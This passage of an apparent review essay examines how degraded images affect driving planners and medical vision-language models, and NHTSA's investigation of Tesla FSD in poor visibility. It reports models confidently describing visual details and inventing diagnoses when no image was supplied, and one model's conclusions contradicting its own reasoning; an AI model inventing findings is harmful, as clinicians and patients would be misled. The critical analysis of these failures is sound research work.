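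The score from NAVSIM, which checks a planned four-second path against recorded traffic, did much better. It correlated with the Bench2Drive driving score at 0.90 across eight planners (p = 0.002). The formula is

NAVSIM score = no collision × on the road × (5 × safety margin + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) ÷ 12

where the safety margin is based on the time to a possible collision. Like the driving score, it multiplies the result down when the car hits something, which path error doesn't do.

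The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision score but ranked third on NAVSIM and only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attributed this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation doesn't fit their own data very well, because their driving scores come from tests under Bench2Drive's rules, which leave slow driving out of the score. SafeDrive could still have lost some points by running out of time.

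Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress predicted driving best (0.83) and collision avoidance worst (0.45). The eight planners' collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, too close together to rank the planners well, so the low figure doesn't show that collisions hardly matter. In Fang and colleagues' NAVSIM tests with heavy noise, collision scores ranged more widely, from 90.4 to 98.6, so they could predict driving better when images are poor.

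None of the eight planners has a language model, and the study compares different planners with each other on clean images only. To use open-loop corruption tests as evidence about driving, researchers need to know whether a planner whose performance drops more under corruption in an open-loop test also drops more in a closed-loop one. Fang and colleagues ran both kinds of test under heavy noise, but on different planners, apart from a single UniAD run in which the car sideswiped a vehicle that was cutting in.

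### Closed-loop driving in heavy noise

Fang and colleagues ran their closed-loop test on Dev10, a subset of ten Bench2Drive routes, and added random noise at severity 5 to the images. SimLingo is the only one of the five systems with a language model.

| System | Driving score, clean → noise | Successful routes | Routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.0 → 68.6 | 7 → 4 | 2 → 4 |
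| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 → 40.6 | 6 → 1 | 2 → 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 → 50.0 | 4 → 2 | 3 → 7 |
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 → 38.7 | 3 → 3 | 5 → 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 → 52.1 | 2 → 2 | 6 → 7 |

TCP-traj's score hardly changed, which makes it look the most robust, but the score had very little room to fall. With clean images, it was only six points higher than that of a car that ignores its sensors. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran this blind car on the same ten routes in *Comfortably Stuck*. It drove at a constant 18 km/h, steered towards the next point on the route, scored 48.6 and completed two routes successfully.

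The blind car can also serve as a rough no-image baseline. SimLingo kept 77% of its driving score under noise, but only about half of its 40-point lead over the blind car. TransFuser++ kept about 6% of its lead, and SparseDriveV2 did worse than the blind car. These figures are approximate because the blind car comes from another laboratory, and testing it isn't the same as running each system on black images.

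The blind car does so well because the route point indicates where to steer. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which planners learned to follow this point as a shortcut. Closed-loop tests remove the hints that recorded human motion gives in open-loop tests, but the route point can still keep a car in its lane when its cameras show almost nothing.

### How much ten routes can show

Together, the five systems collided on 18 of 50 runs with clean images and 33 of 50 with noise. Successful runs fell from 22 to 12, and every system collided on more routes with noise. This is decent evidence that heavy noise makes closed-loop driving worse, although all five systems drove the same ten routes.

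The test is much weaker evidence about any one system. A single route can change the driving score by up to ten points, and Wang and colleagues report that the score varies by about five points between runs of the same model. Fang and colleagues averaged their main results over three runs, but all the closed-loop success rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each comes from a single run.

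The work-zone study *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the uncertainty. It compared two planners on 64 road layouts, most in several kinds of weather, and found a 5-point difference, with a 95% interval of about 8 points either way. With only ten layouts, the interval would be about 20 points either way.

By that standard, SimLingo's 20.4-point drop is borderline and SparseDriveV2's 42.0-point drop is probably real. The comparison could be somewhat more precise than that standard implies, because each system drove the same routes with and without noise. Even so, the gap between the two drops isn't enough to conclude that a language model protected SimLingo, and the two systems differ in many other ways.

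The results for Fang and colleagues' adaptation method call for even more caution. The method raised SimLingo's score in noise from 68.6 to 74.2 and its successes from four to six. But when Fang and colleagues tried several configurations, they reported the one that scored highest on these routes. With adaptation, TCP-traj scored 56.0 in noise, higher than it scored on clean images without adaptation, and the difference is more likely due to luck than to better vision.

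### Fog and storms in a larger simulator test

Sahu and colleagues ran a larger test that includes SimLingo. They designed 76 work-zone scenarios in CARLA and simulated each one on a clear day, at a foggy dusk and on a stormy night. Their main comparison covers 211 of the resulting routes. Their own planner, BF++, has no language model.

| System | Clear day | Foggy dusk | Stormy night |
|---|---|---|---|
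| SimLingo | 60.1 | 59.8 | 57.9 |
| BF++ with camera | 65.8 | 64.1 | 59.0 |
| BF++ with camera and lidar | 68.0 | 63.7 | 61.6 |
| TransFuser++ | 25.2 | 26.5 | 26.4 |

SimLingo lost 0.3 points in fog and 2.2 in the storm, a tenth or less of what it lost in heavy noise on Dev10. One likely reason is that SimLingo learned to drive in the same simulator and may have seen its weather in training, while strong pixel noise would have been unfamiliar. If so, the result is better evidence about familiar simulated weather than about fog in general. Rendered fog still improves on a flat overlay in one way, because the simulator can hide distant objects more than near ones.

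The routes may also have been too difficult to show the effect of weather. SimLingo scored 87.7 when Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran it on all 220 Bench2Drive routes, so work zones lowered its score by almost 28 points even in clear weather. A car that turns into the wrong side of a row of cones in sunshine can't do much worse on that route in fog. The clearest example is TransFuser++, whose score rose slightly in bad weather but was already so low that it had little room to fall.

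Lidar didn't clearly help in this test. The BF++ version with lidar lost 4.3 points in fog, and the camera version lost 1.7. This is only a partial test of lidar, because both versions use a separate lidar to slow down and stop for obstacles. Even the "camera" version had a way to detect a barrier that was not visible on camera.

Other researchers have tested planners without a language model under a wider range of faults. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) simulate eight camera faults, including mud, flare and motion blur, and five lidar faults. Their planner estimates how reliable each part of an image is. If mud covers one corner, the planner can give that corner less weight and still use the rest. A system that only rates the camera as a whole has to either keep the muddy corner or discard the entire image.

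Tao and colleagues report that their planner gets better driving scores than comparable planners when the camera, the lidar or both are degraded. They trained it on the same types of fault used in the test, but tested it on new routes with separately sampled severities. An unfamiliar type of fault would be a harder test. The planner's most useful feature for deployment may be an overall uncertainty value, which is meant to rise when the sensors are badly degraded. A safety system could use that value to slow or stop the car, but this would improve the driving score only if it prevented enough infractions to make up for the lost distance.

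### Faults in Bench2Drive's protocol

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran the blind car while investigating Bench2Drive. They found that Bench2Drive's default controller, which turns a model's planned path into steering commands, often steers toward the next route point instead of following the path. The controller calculates a steering angle for each and uses the route-point angle whenever it is smaller or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios, it used the route-point angle in more than half of all frames.

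With this behaviour switched off, UniAD's driving score on Dev10 fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and its successful routes from three to none. VAD's score barely changed (52.4 and 52.5). So the controller had done much of UniAD's steering, and the two models' nearly equal original scores hid a large difference between them.

This fault matters even more for corruption tests. If noise makes a model steer towards a wall, the controller may replace that command with a sensible one from the route, and the model will appear robust in the test. The controller may also override a correct command. If a model swerves around an obstacle it has only just detected through fog, the controller may choose the smaller angle and steer back towards the obstacle.

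Of the eight systems Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined, only UniAD and VAD pass their paths to this controller. SimLingo and SparseDriveV2 don't, so the fault can't explain why their scores drop under noise. The study didn't examine TCP-traj. If its steering goes through the same controller, that would be another reason noise hardly changed its score.

The route point causes a second problem. It was typically about 5 metres ahead of the car in UniAD's training data but 65 metres ahead during evaluation, so the model received unfamiliar input even when the images were clean. After the researchers corrected this as well, UniAD's score rose from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3. A corruption test with the original settings therefore measures the effect of bad images on a model already impaired by unfamiliar route input.

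Bench2Drive's comfort score has a different flaw. It divides the drive into one-second segments and counts how many are comfortable, so a stationary car passes every segment. Errors in units and sampling rate also make the score fail nearly all normal driving. Across eight systems, the correlation between comfort and time spent standing still was 0.97. A model that stops in fog would therefore get a higher comfort score. The researchers' corrected version measures comfort by distance instead of time, which reduces the correlation to 0.06.

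### Testing answers and driving on the same models

None of these studies measures how corruption affects both a model's answers and its closed-loop driving. *DriveHierarchy* tests 15 models on both question answering and driving but reports no results with corrupted images. Fang and colleagues tested only SimLingo's driving on corrupted images, while Mammen and colleagues tested only Alpamayo 1.5's answers to questions about them.

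SimLingo would be a good first model for a study that tests both driving and question answering, since Renz and colleagues trained a version of it to do both. The researchers could run it on all 220 Bench2Drive routes with clean images, black images and several corruptions. They could then apply the same corruptions to frames from the clean runs and ask the model about the objects that matter on each route. CARLA records where every object is, so software could generate the correct answers.

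For each corruption, the study would compare the share of the visual gain that the model keeps when answering questions with the share of its lead over black-image runs that it keeps when driving. If the same corruptions do the most damage to both answers and driving, developers could use cheap question tests to decide which conditions to simulate. Without the black-image runs, a model that mainly follows the route point would look robust. The study should also record speed and safe stops separately, so that sensible caution doesn't count as failure.

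By the same rough scaling as before, 220 routes would reduce the uncertainty to about 4 points either way, enough to detect a drop as large as SimLingo's in noise but not one as small as its drop in fog. *DriveHierarchy* needed about 20 hours per model for its 100 scenarios. Five corruptions at three severities, plus clean and black images, make 17 conditions, so running 100 scenarios once in each condition would take a manageable two weeks or so per model.

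## Experiments on degraded medical images

Clinical assistants and benchmark models both output text, but in most tests on medical images the model only has to choose a diagnosis. Few tests involve reports or the clinicians who sign them.

### Choosing a label from a list

In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) introduced MediMeta-C, a benchmark that applies seven corruptions, such as noise, motion blur and pixelation, at five severities to five kinds of medical image. They tested five models of the same type as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

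Such a model converts the image and a short text naming each possible label into vectors, then picks the label whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. It can't write a report, list a second disease or flag the image as too blurred to read.

The table gives three models' accuracy on clean images and their average accuracy over all corruptions. The researchers developed RobustMedCLIP themselves, fine-tuning it on a tenth of the clean training images. The second column shows what a model could score without using the image, by guessing at random (the first three rows) or by always giving the more common label (the last two).

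| Images | Score without looking | CLIP | UniMedCLIP | RobustMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 12.5% | 17.8 → 18.4% | 11.6 → 14.7% | 80.1 → 42.7% |
| Retinal cross-sections (OCT) | 25% | 24.3 → 24.9% | 24.7 → 25.0% | 67.7 → 48.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 33% | 37.5 → 37.0% | 37.5 → 38.6% | 60.9 → 50.8% |
| Mammograms | 60.4% | 41.1 → 42.2% | 39.6 → 39.6% | 60.7 → 60.6% |
| Photographs of the retina | 79.1% | 78.3 → 78.8% | 78.9 → 78.7% | 79.4 → 71.6% |

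These accuracies don't support Imam and colleagues' conclusion that existing models degrade severely. The four existing models' scores, averaged over the five kinds of image, changed by between −2 and +1 points, because most of the models were little better than guessing to begin with. UniMedCLIP scored exactly 39.57% on mammograms in all eight conditions, so it almost certainly gave every image the same label.

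RobustMedCLIP, the only model that had clearly learned some of the tasks, lost 15 points of accuracy on average and 37 on blood cells. Impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels at random, cut its blood-cell accuracy to 19.1%, while brightness changes left it at 67.6%.

The benchmark's main measure hides this loss because it compares each model with CLIP instead of with its own clean score:

corruption error = 100 × the model's errors ÷ CLIP's errors under the same corruption

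RobustMedCLIP's average of 70.1 on blood cells is the best of the five, although the model lost nearly half its accuracy. On retinal photographs, CLIP probably classified almost every eye as abnormal, and corruption has little effect on a model that does that. This would explain why RobustMedCLIP's 134.1 on those photographs makes it look much less robust than CLIP.

*MedProbCLIP* (2026) tests whether models can match a chest X-ray with its written report. This is closer to report writing, although the models only find existing reports. Noise was the most damaging of the four corruptions tested, even when mild.

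### Diagnosing from images with artifacts

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, mostly tested models that answer in words, including GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and MedGemma. They asked the models whether each of 200 brain MRI scans, 200 OCT scans and 200 chest X-rays showed disease. Half of the images in each set showed disease.

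Software added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation to the medical images. Weak artifacts left the images readable. The researchers intended strong artifacts to make the images unreadable, so that the right response was to flag poor quality.

| Images | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Relative change with weak artifacts | Strong artifacts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 19.4% |
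| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | −9.1% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | 11.5% |

Accuracy on X-rays fell by an average of about 6 points, which was roughly 60% of the models' small lead over the 50% that guessing would score. Some losses were much larger than the average. Weak noise cut the X-ray accuracy of BiomedCLIP, a label-picking model, from 76.0% to 46.6%.

Cheng and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, which complicates these figures. On X-rays with weak motion artifacts, GPT-4o detected 80.9% of diseased cases when the prompt allowed only a category as the answer, but only 33.1% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. This drop was far larger than those caused by most artifacts, and the researchers attribute it to more frequent refusals.

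Degrading the images sometimes raised accuracy. Cropping MRI scans raised one Claude version's accuracy by 13.3%, to 73.9%, perhaps because it removed the blank background. Uneven brightness raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.9%, possibly because the model refused less often. With 200 images, each accuracy is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

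The flagging results matter more for deployment. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 82.5% of MRI scans with strong motion, the October version 62.9% and GPT-4o 23.0%. A hospital that updated its model could have lost some of this protection without noticing. The June version flagged no strongly rotated scans, but counting this as a failure is harsh because a rotated scan still contains most of its information. The study also doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, and a system that rejects many good scans would be of little use.

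Models flagged far fewer bad images when the prompt allowed only "diseased" or "normal" as answers. On one set of badly degraded MRI scans, the October version flagged 5.1% with that prompt, compared with 62.9% when it could answer freely. Multiple-choice corruption benchmarks restrict answers in the same way, so they can't measure whether a model detects degraded images.

MedGemma's conclusion also contradicted its own reasoning on 20.4% of unaltered X-rays and 42.7% of those with weak motion. A clinician who checked only the reasoning could miss a wrong conclusion.

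Cheng and colleagues also used retinal photographs with real faults, from Chinese hospitals. MedGemma's accuracy was 41% lower on poor but readable photographs than on good ones, mainly because it called many more healthy eyes diseased. It flagged 78% of the unreadable photographs. These results broadly agree with those for synthetic artifacts, but the good and poor photographs show different eyes, so image quality may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

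*Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) simulates faults specific to each type of scanner, such as aliasing in MRI, where part of the body appears on the wrong side of the image. It also corrupts the questions. Random typing errors lowered accuracy by about 5 points, a drop similar to the one weak artifacts caused in Cheng and colleagues' X-ray test.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are long out of date, and there seems to be no equally detailed artifact test of the strongest models of late 2026.

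### Medical questions without their images

Cheng and colleagues' questions contained few clues to the answer. Many medical question sets include a patient's history, and a model can often answer from that alone, much as models answered DriveBench questions when the images were black. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested this by removing the images from case questions based on the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the image.

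The table shows GPT-5's results. The last column shows how much of the visual gain the model would lose if a corruption lowered its score by a hypothetical 3 points.

| Questions | With images | Without | Visual gain | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% | 3.7 points | 82% |
| NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% | 13.3 points | 23% |
| NEJM, image required | 66.3% | 37.7% | 28.6 points | 11% |

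The same 3-point drop could mean that a corruption removed most of the benefit GPT-5 got from the images or only a small part of it.

Even on the questions that require an image, GPT-5 scored above the 20% expected from guessing when it was given no image. Its score fell to 20% when Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, so it had probably been using clues in the original options. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer.

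In the same study, replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points, apparently because models ruled that option out instead of using it to express doubt. An "image unreadable" option in a corruption benchmark might fail in the same way.

In another test, Gu and colleagues swapped the images in 40 questions so that a different option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They take this as a sign of brittle shortcuts, but it also shows that the model used the images. A model that relied only on the text would have kept its old answers and got nearly all of these questions wrong.

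*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the no-image test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Without images, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their scores across six general and medical benchmarks.

The researchers also trained a small text-only model on a large set of chest X-ray questions. On held-out questions, it outscored the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This model would appear perfectly robust in an image-corruption test on those questions, because it never receives an image.

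A missing image is the most severe corruption possible. When Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro's invented diagnoses tended to be of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. If an image failed to upload in a hospital, a clinician could receive a plausible but invented finding.

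The no-image score also depends on the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when it was given only the question. Researchers who calculate a visual gain therefore need to report which prompt they used.

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the tested models can answer without the image. This left 240 of 1,042 microscopy questions, on which GPT-5.1's accuracy was 15.4%, compared with 61.5% on the full set. The drop exaggerates the problem, partly because three models guessing independently among five options would remove about 49% of the questions by luck alone. Many of the remaining questions also probably have text that points to a wrong answer, which would explain a score below chance. The researchers advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models involved.

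*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image, and tests whether the model's internal state reveals the difference. A clinical system could run the same comparison on every case. An unchanged answer would need careful interpretation, since a model may well call a healthy scan normal with or without the image.

### Draft reports from poor X-rays

Only one study seems to have scored draft reports written from X-rays with real quality problems. In *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade the quality of images in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Several systems then wrote reports from images of each grade. The table shows the results for R2GenGPT, a specialised report-writing system.

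| Measure | Standard | Mildly poor | Severely poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in wording (BLEU-4) | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.095 |
| Precision of findings | 0.337 | 0.353 | 0.320 |
| Recall of findings | 0.254 | 0.288 | 0.274 |

Precision is the share of the draft's findings that the radiologist also reported, so invented findings lower it. Recall is the share of the radiologist's findings that the draft mentions, so missed findings lower it.

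Only the overlap in wording fell much, although Zhu and colleagues describe a severe loss of performance. The measures of missed and invented findings hardly changed, and the same was true of GPT-5.2. It is more worrying that the drafts were poor even on standard images, where R2GenGPT missed about three-quarters of the findings.

The poor images came from sicker patients, so this result doesn't show that poor image quality is harmless. Tubes, pacemakers and other devices appeared in 63% of the severely poor images and 51% of the mildly poor ones. A model that often reports such common findings, whatever the image shows, will be right more often about sicker patients, which could hide a real decline in its ability to read the images.

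The quality grades are also uncertain. Zhu and colleagues validated the grader on 100 pairs of X-rays in which a technician had retaken a poor picture within 30 minutes. They counted a pair as correct if the grader rated the first picture no better than the second, and it scored 99%. But a grader that gave every picture the same rating would have scored 100%.

These retake pairs are the most valuable part of the study, because both images show the same patient and the fault is real. The published scores don't cover them. Running the report-writing models on both images would be an easy way to measure how many findings they miss because of a real fault.

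Training R2GenGPT to rely on features that stay useful across quality levels raised its combined score for findings from 0.291 to 0.321 on mildly poor images. On severely poor images, the score rose only from 0.275 to 0.277.

Synthetic corruption keeps the patient the same, but real faults often occur together and are more common in patients who are too ill to hold still or stand. Some of MediMeta-C's corruptions are also hard to connect with real equipment. Zoom blur, for example, imitates a camera moving towards its subject, which doesn't happen in mammography.

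Agnihotri and colleagues measured how well scores on software-corrupted street scenes predict scores in real bad weather. Nobody appears to have done the equivalent for medical VLMs.

Results on ordinary X-rays provide a baseline. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study in which raters identified missed findings in 18.5% of assessments of AI reports and 17.8% of assessments of radiologists' reports. They identified invented findings in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively.

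*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* checks reports against CT scans, which can reveal findings that a radiologist would also miss on the X-ray. MedGemma's reports had a median of 275 words, compared with 5 for the radiologists' reports, so they give a clinician much more to check. The study didn't deliberately degrade the images.

### Images that look better than they are

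A scan can also lose information without looking degraded. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) warn that this can happen when AI software reconstructs or sharpens a scan. Hospitals use this software to scan faster or with less radiation. Their central point is that the software can make an image look sharper but can't add information about the patient that the scanner didn't collect. Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the views in the paper are their own.

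They show this by adding an artificial lesion to a brain MRI scan. At four times the normal scanning speed, the lesion was visible in both the conventional and the AI reconstruction. At eight times, it disappeared from both. The conventional image looked obviously poor, so a radiologist would have known not to trust it, but the AI image looked good enough to use for a diagnosis. Its pixel error was also lower than that of the conventional image at four times the normal speed, which still showed the lesion.

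Delfino and colleagues also cite a study by Jensen and colleagues of liver metastases in CT scans. Radiologists found 159 of 161 lesions (98.8%) on conventional scans at the standard dose, but only 136 (84.5%) on AI-reconstructed scans at a reduced dose. Yet they rated the AI images slightly higher for quality, at 3.6 out of 5 against 3.4. Delfino and colleagues acknowledge that the lower dose could have caused some or all of the loss, since the study changed both the dose and the reconstruction method.

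These examples show a gap in corruption tests, which mostly add visible faults. A clinical assistant that flagged every grainy scan could still accept a smooth scan that is missing a lesion, and so could a radiologist. No study seems to have tested VLMs on enhanced images of this kind.

### Clinicians working with AI drafts

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of clinicians using AI drafts. It covered 11,980 X-ray readings during live care at a US hospital system, in which radiologists started from an AI draft. Reports took an average of 160 seconds, compared with 189 before. Radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had involved AI and found no difference in clinical accuracy.

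This is good evidence about typical images, but the study doesn't report results for poor ones separately. If 5% of the X-rays were poor, only about 20 of the 400 AI-assisted reports under review would have come from them, which is far too few to reveal a problem.

Smaller studies also found that drafts save time. In an experiment covered by Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, five radiologists' average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, and they detected some conditions more often. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, the readers accepted more drafts without changes as the study went on. The researchers interpret this as growing confidence, which is good only if the drafts are reliable.

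Researchers need to know which drafts are wrong to test whether clinicians catch errors. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write drafts for 20 chest CT scans and plant one to three errors in half of the drafts. Three readers averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with the drafts and 0.38 with a standard template.

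That is about 8 errors in 30 reports against 11 in 29, so the study is much too small to show that wrong drafts are safe. Four authors, including the senior one, work part-time for a company that makes radiology AI.

Mammography studies give more reason for concern, though they test AI suggestions instead of written drafts. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) describes a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers detected a median of 71% of cancers without AI and 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancers.

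Suppose an AI system misses 10% of cancers. If readers caught 71% of these, as they would unaided, 2.9% of all cancers would go undetected. If they caught only 39%, the share would rise to 6.1%. Multiplying the AI's error rate by that of an unaided reader would therefore understate the risk by about half.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found an even stronger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

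The first ten suggestions were always correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. A hospital would probably accept only a much lower error rate, so these figures don't transfer directly to practice. The review adds that fluent text from a language model could increase readers' trust further, but it found no study that tested this directly.

Other recent experiments look at how models present their reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared explanation formats in a randomised experiment with 2,020 assessments. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports research suggesting that expertise helps clinicians recognise persuasive but unsound reasoning.

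No published study appears to have given clinicians AI drafts written from degraded images, although this situation matters most. Zhu and colleagues' retake pairs would suit such an experiment. Radiologists could report on the first, poor image with and without an AI draft, and the second image would help show which findings they had missed.

### From lost accuracy to missed diagnoses

Suppose a corruption test shows that accuracy falls by 5 points. The number of patients this would affect depends on three other figures: prevalence (the share of patients who have the disease), sensitivity, and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the system correctly clears). For N patients:

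missed cases = N × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)

false alarms = N × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Huang and colleagues' system searched 97,651 X-rays for unexpected cases of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) that needed urgent attention. There were 33 such cases, a prevalence of 0.034%. The system flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%. It also flagged 54 other X-rays, which gives a specificity of about 99.9%.

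Overall accuracy is almost useless as a measure here. The system classified 99.94% of the X-rays correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would have classified 99.97% correctly.

Suppose that poor images lower accuracy by 5 points in a test where half of the patients have the disease, as in Cheng and colleagues' study. Accuracy in such a test is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the loss could come from a 10-point fall in either. The table shows each possibility for all 97,651 X-rays, first at the real prevalence and then at an illustrative 5%.

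| Prevalence | Missed cases if sensitivity falls 10 points | False alarms if specificity falls 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.034% | 9 → 12 | 54 → 9,816 |
| 5% | 1,332 → 1,820 | 51 → 9,328 |

The same 5-point loss could mean 3 more missed cases, 488 more missed cases or more than 9,000 extra false alarms. If only a tenth of the X-rays were of poor quality, each number would be a tenth as large.

Image artifacts could plausibly cause both missed disease and false alarms. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, weak artifacts lowered sensitivity on MRI and OCT scans but raised it on X-rays, where they can look like the cloudy patches of pneumonia. A mean accuracy loss over all three kinds of image would combine the two kinds of error.

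When a system fails to flag a case, the diagnosis isn't necessarily missed either. Huang and colleagues ran their pneumothorax system in the background while radiologists read every X-ray as usual. The radiologists reported all nine cases that the system missed, and described eight of them as small, suspected or uncertain.

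## Records from the field: crashes in poor visibility and unreadable clinical images

Records from deployed systems cover real fog and real injuries, but they are much messier than experimental data because nobody holds the other conditions constant and record keepers often leave out important details. The most detailed public case is a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises.

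### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

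By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine such crashes, with one death and one injury. On 18 March it replaced the preliminary evaluation with an engineering analysis, EA26002. In this phase the agency does deeper technical testing and makes comparisons with other manufacturers, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It is usually the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

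The number of vehicles under investigation rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754. Both figures are estimates of how many cars have FSD, and the later one includes the 2025 and 2026 model years. The increase doesn't mean that NHTSA found a fault in almost 800,000 more cars.

The alleged defect also became more specific. In 2024 NHTSA described it as a failure of the system's controls to "react appropriately" to poor visibility, such as fog or glare. In 2026 the agency described it as a failure to detect that the system was degraded and to warn the driver appropriately.

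Tesla developed its degradation detection when it began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021 and rely only on cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the record that closed the preliminary evaluation, found that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes of the same kind, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

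The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

That is weak support for the update, since an earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it. But nine crashes are too few to judge the update by. Even if they were a random sample of all such crashes, three of nine would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

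The record that opened the engineering analysis has the same title and date. In it, NHTSA raises concerns about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated", although the agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also lists six recent incidents that it will analyse. If any of the cars in those incidents had the update, their crashes would be a better test of the update than Tesla's estimate.

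On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. One of the eight covers the details of each crash, including the software version. By early December there was no public sign of a recall or of the case closing. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean finishing this one by September 2027.

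### How early a warning has to come

A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the distance needed to stop is

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 42 + 55 = 97 metres

Suppose fog limits visibility to 100 metres and a stationary car comes into view. An alert at that moment gives the driver just enough room to stop. If the alert comes one second later, the driver hits the car at about 67 km/h. A driver who has been relying on FSD may well need more than 1.5 seconds to react.

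The system therefore has to react to the fog itself, before an obstacle appears. NHTSA likewise asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the handover. It also asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all.

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked why. The agency writes that drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. A silent yellow message seems less likely to warn drivers than a red one with a chime.

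False alarms are one possible reason for the change. Suppose the cameras are degraded for 100 out of every 10,000 minutes of driving. A detector that recognises 90% of the degraded minutes and wrongly flags 2% of the clear ones would flag 90 minutes correctly and 198 wrongly. More than two-thirds of its alerts would be false, and drivers would soon ignore them. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more fog.

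NHTSA has asked for the figures needed to judge this trade-off. It wants the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses for two of Tesla's detectors, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It has also asked what Tesla did to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases.

### Whether FSD contains a language model

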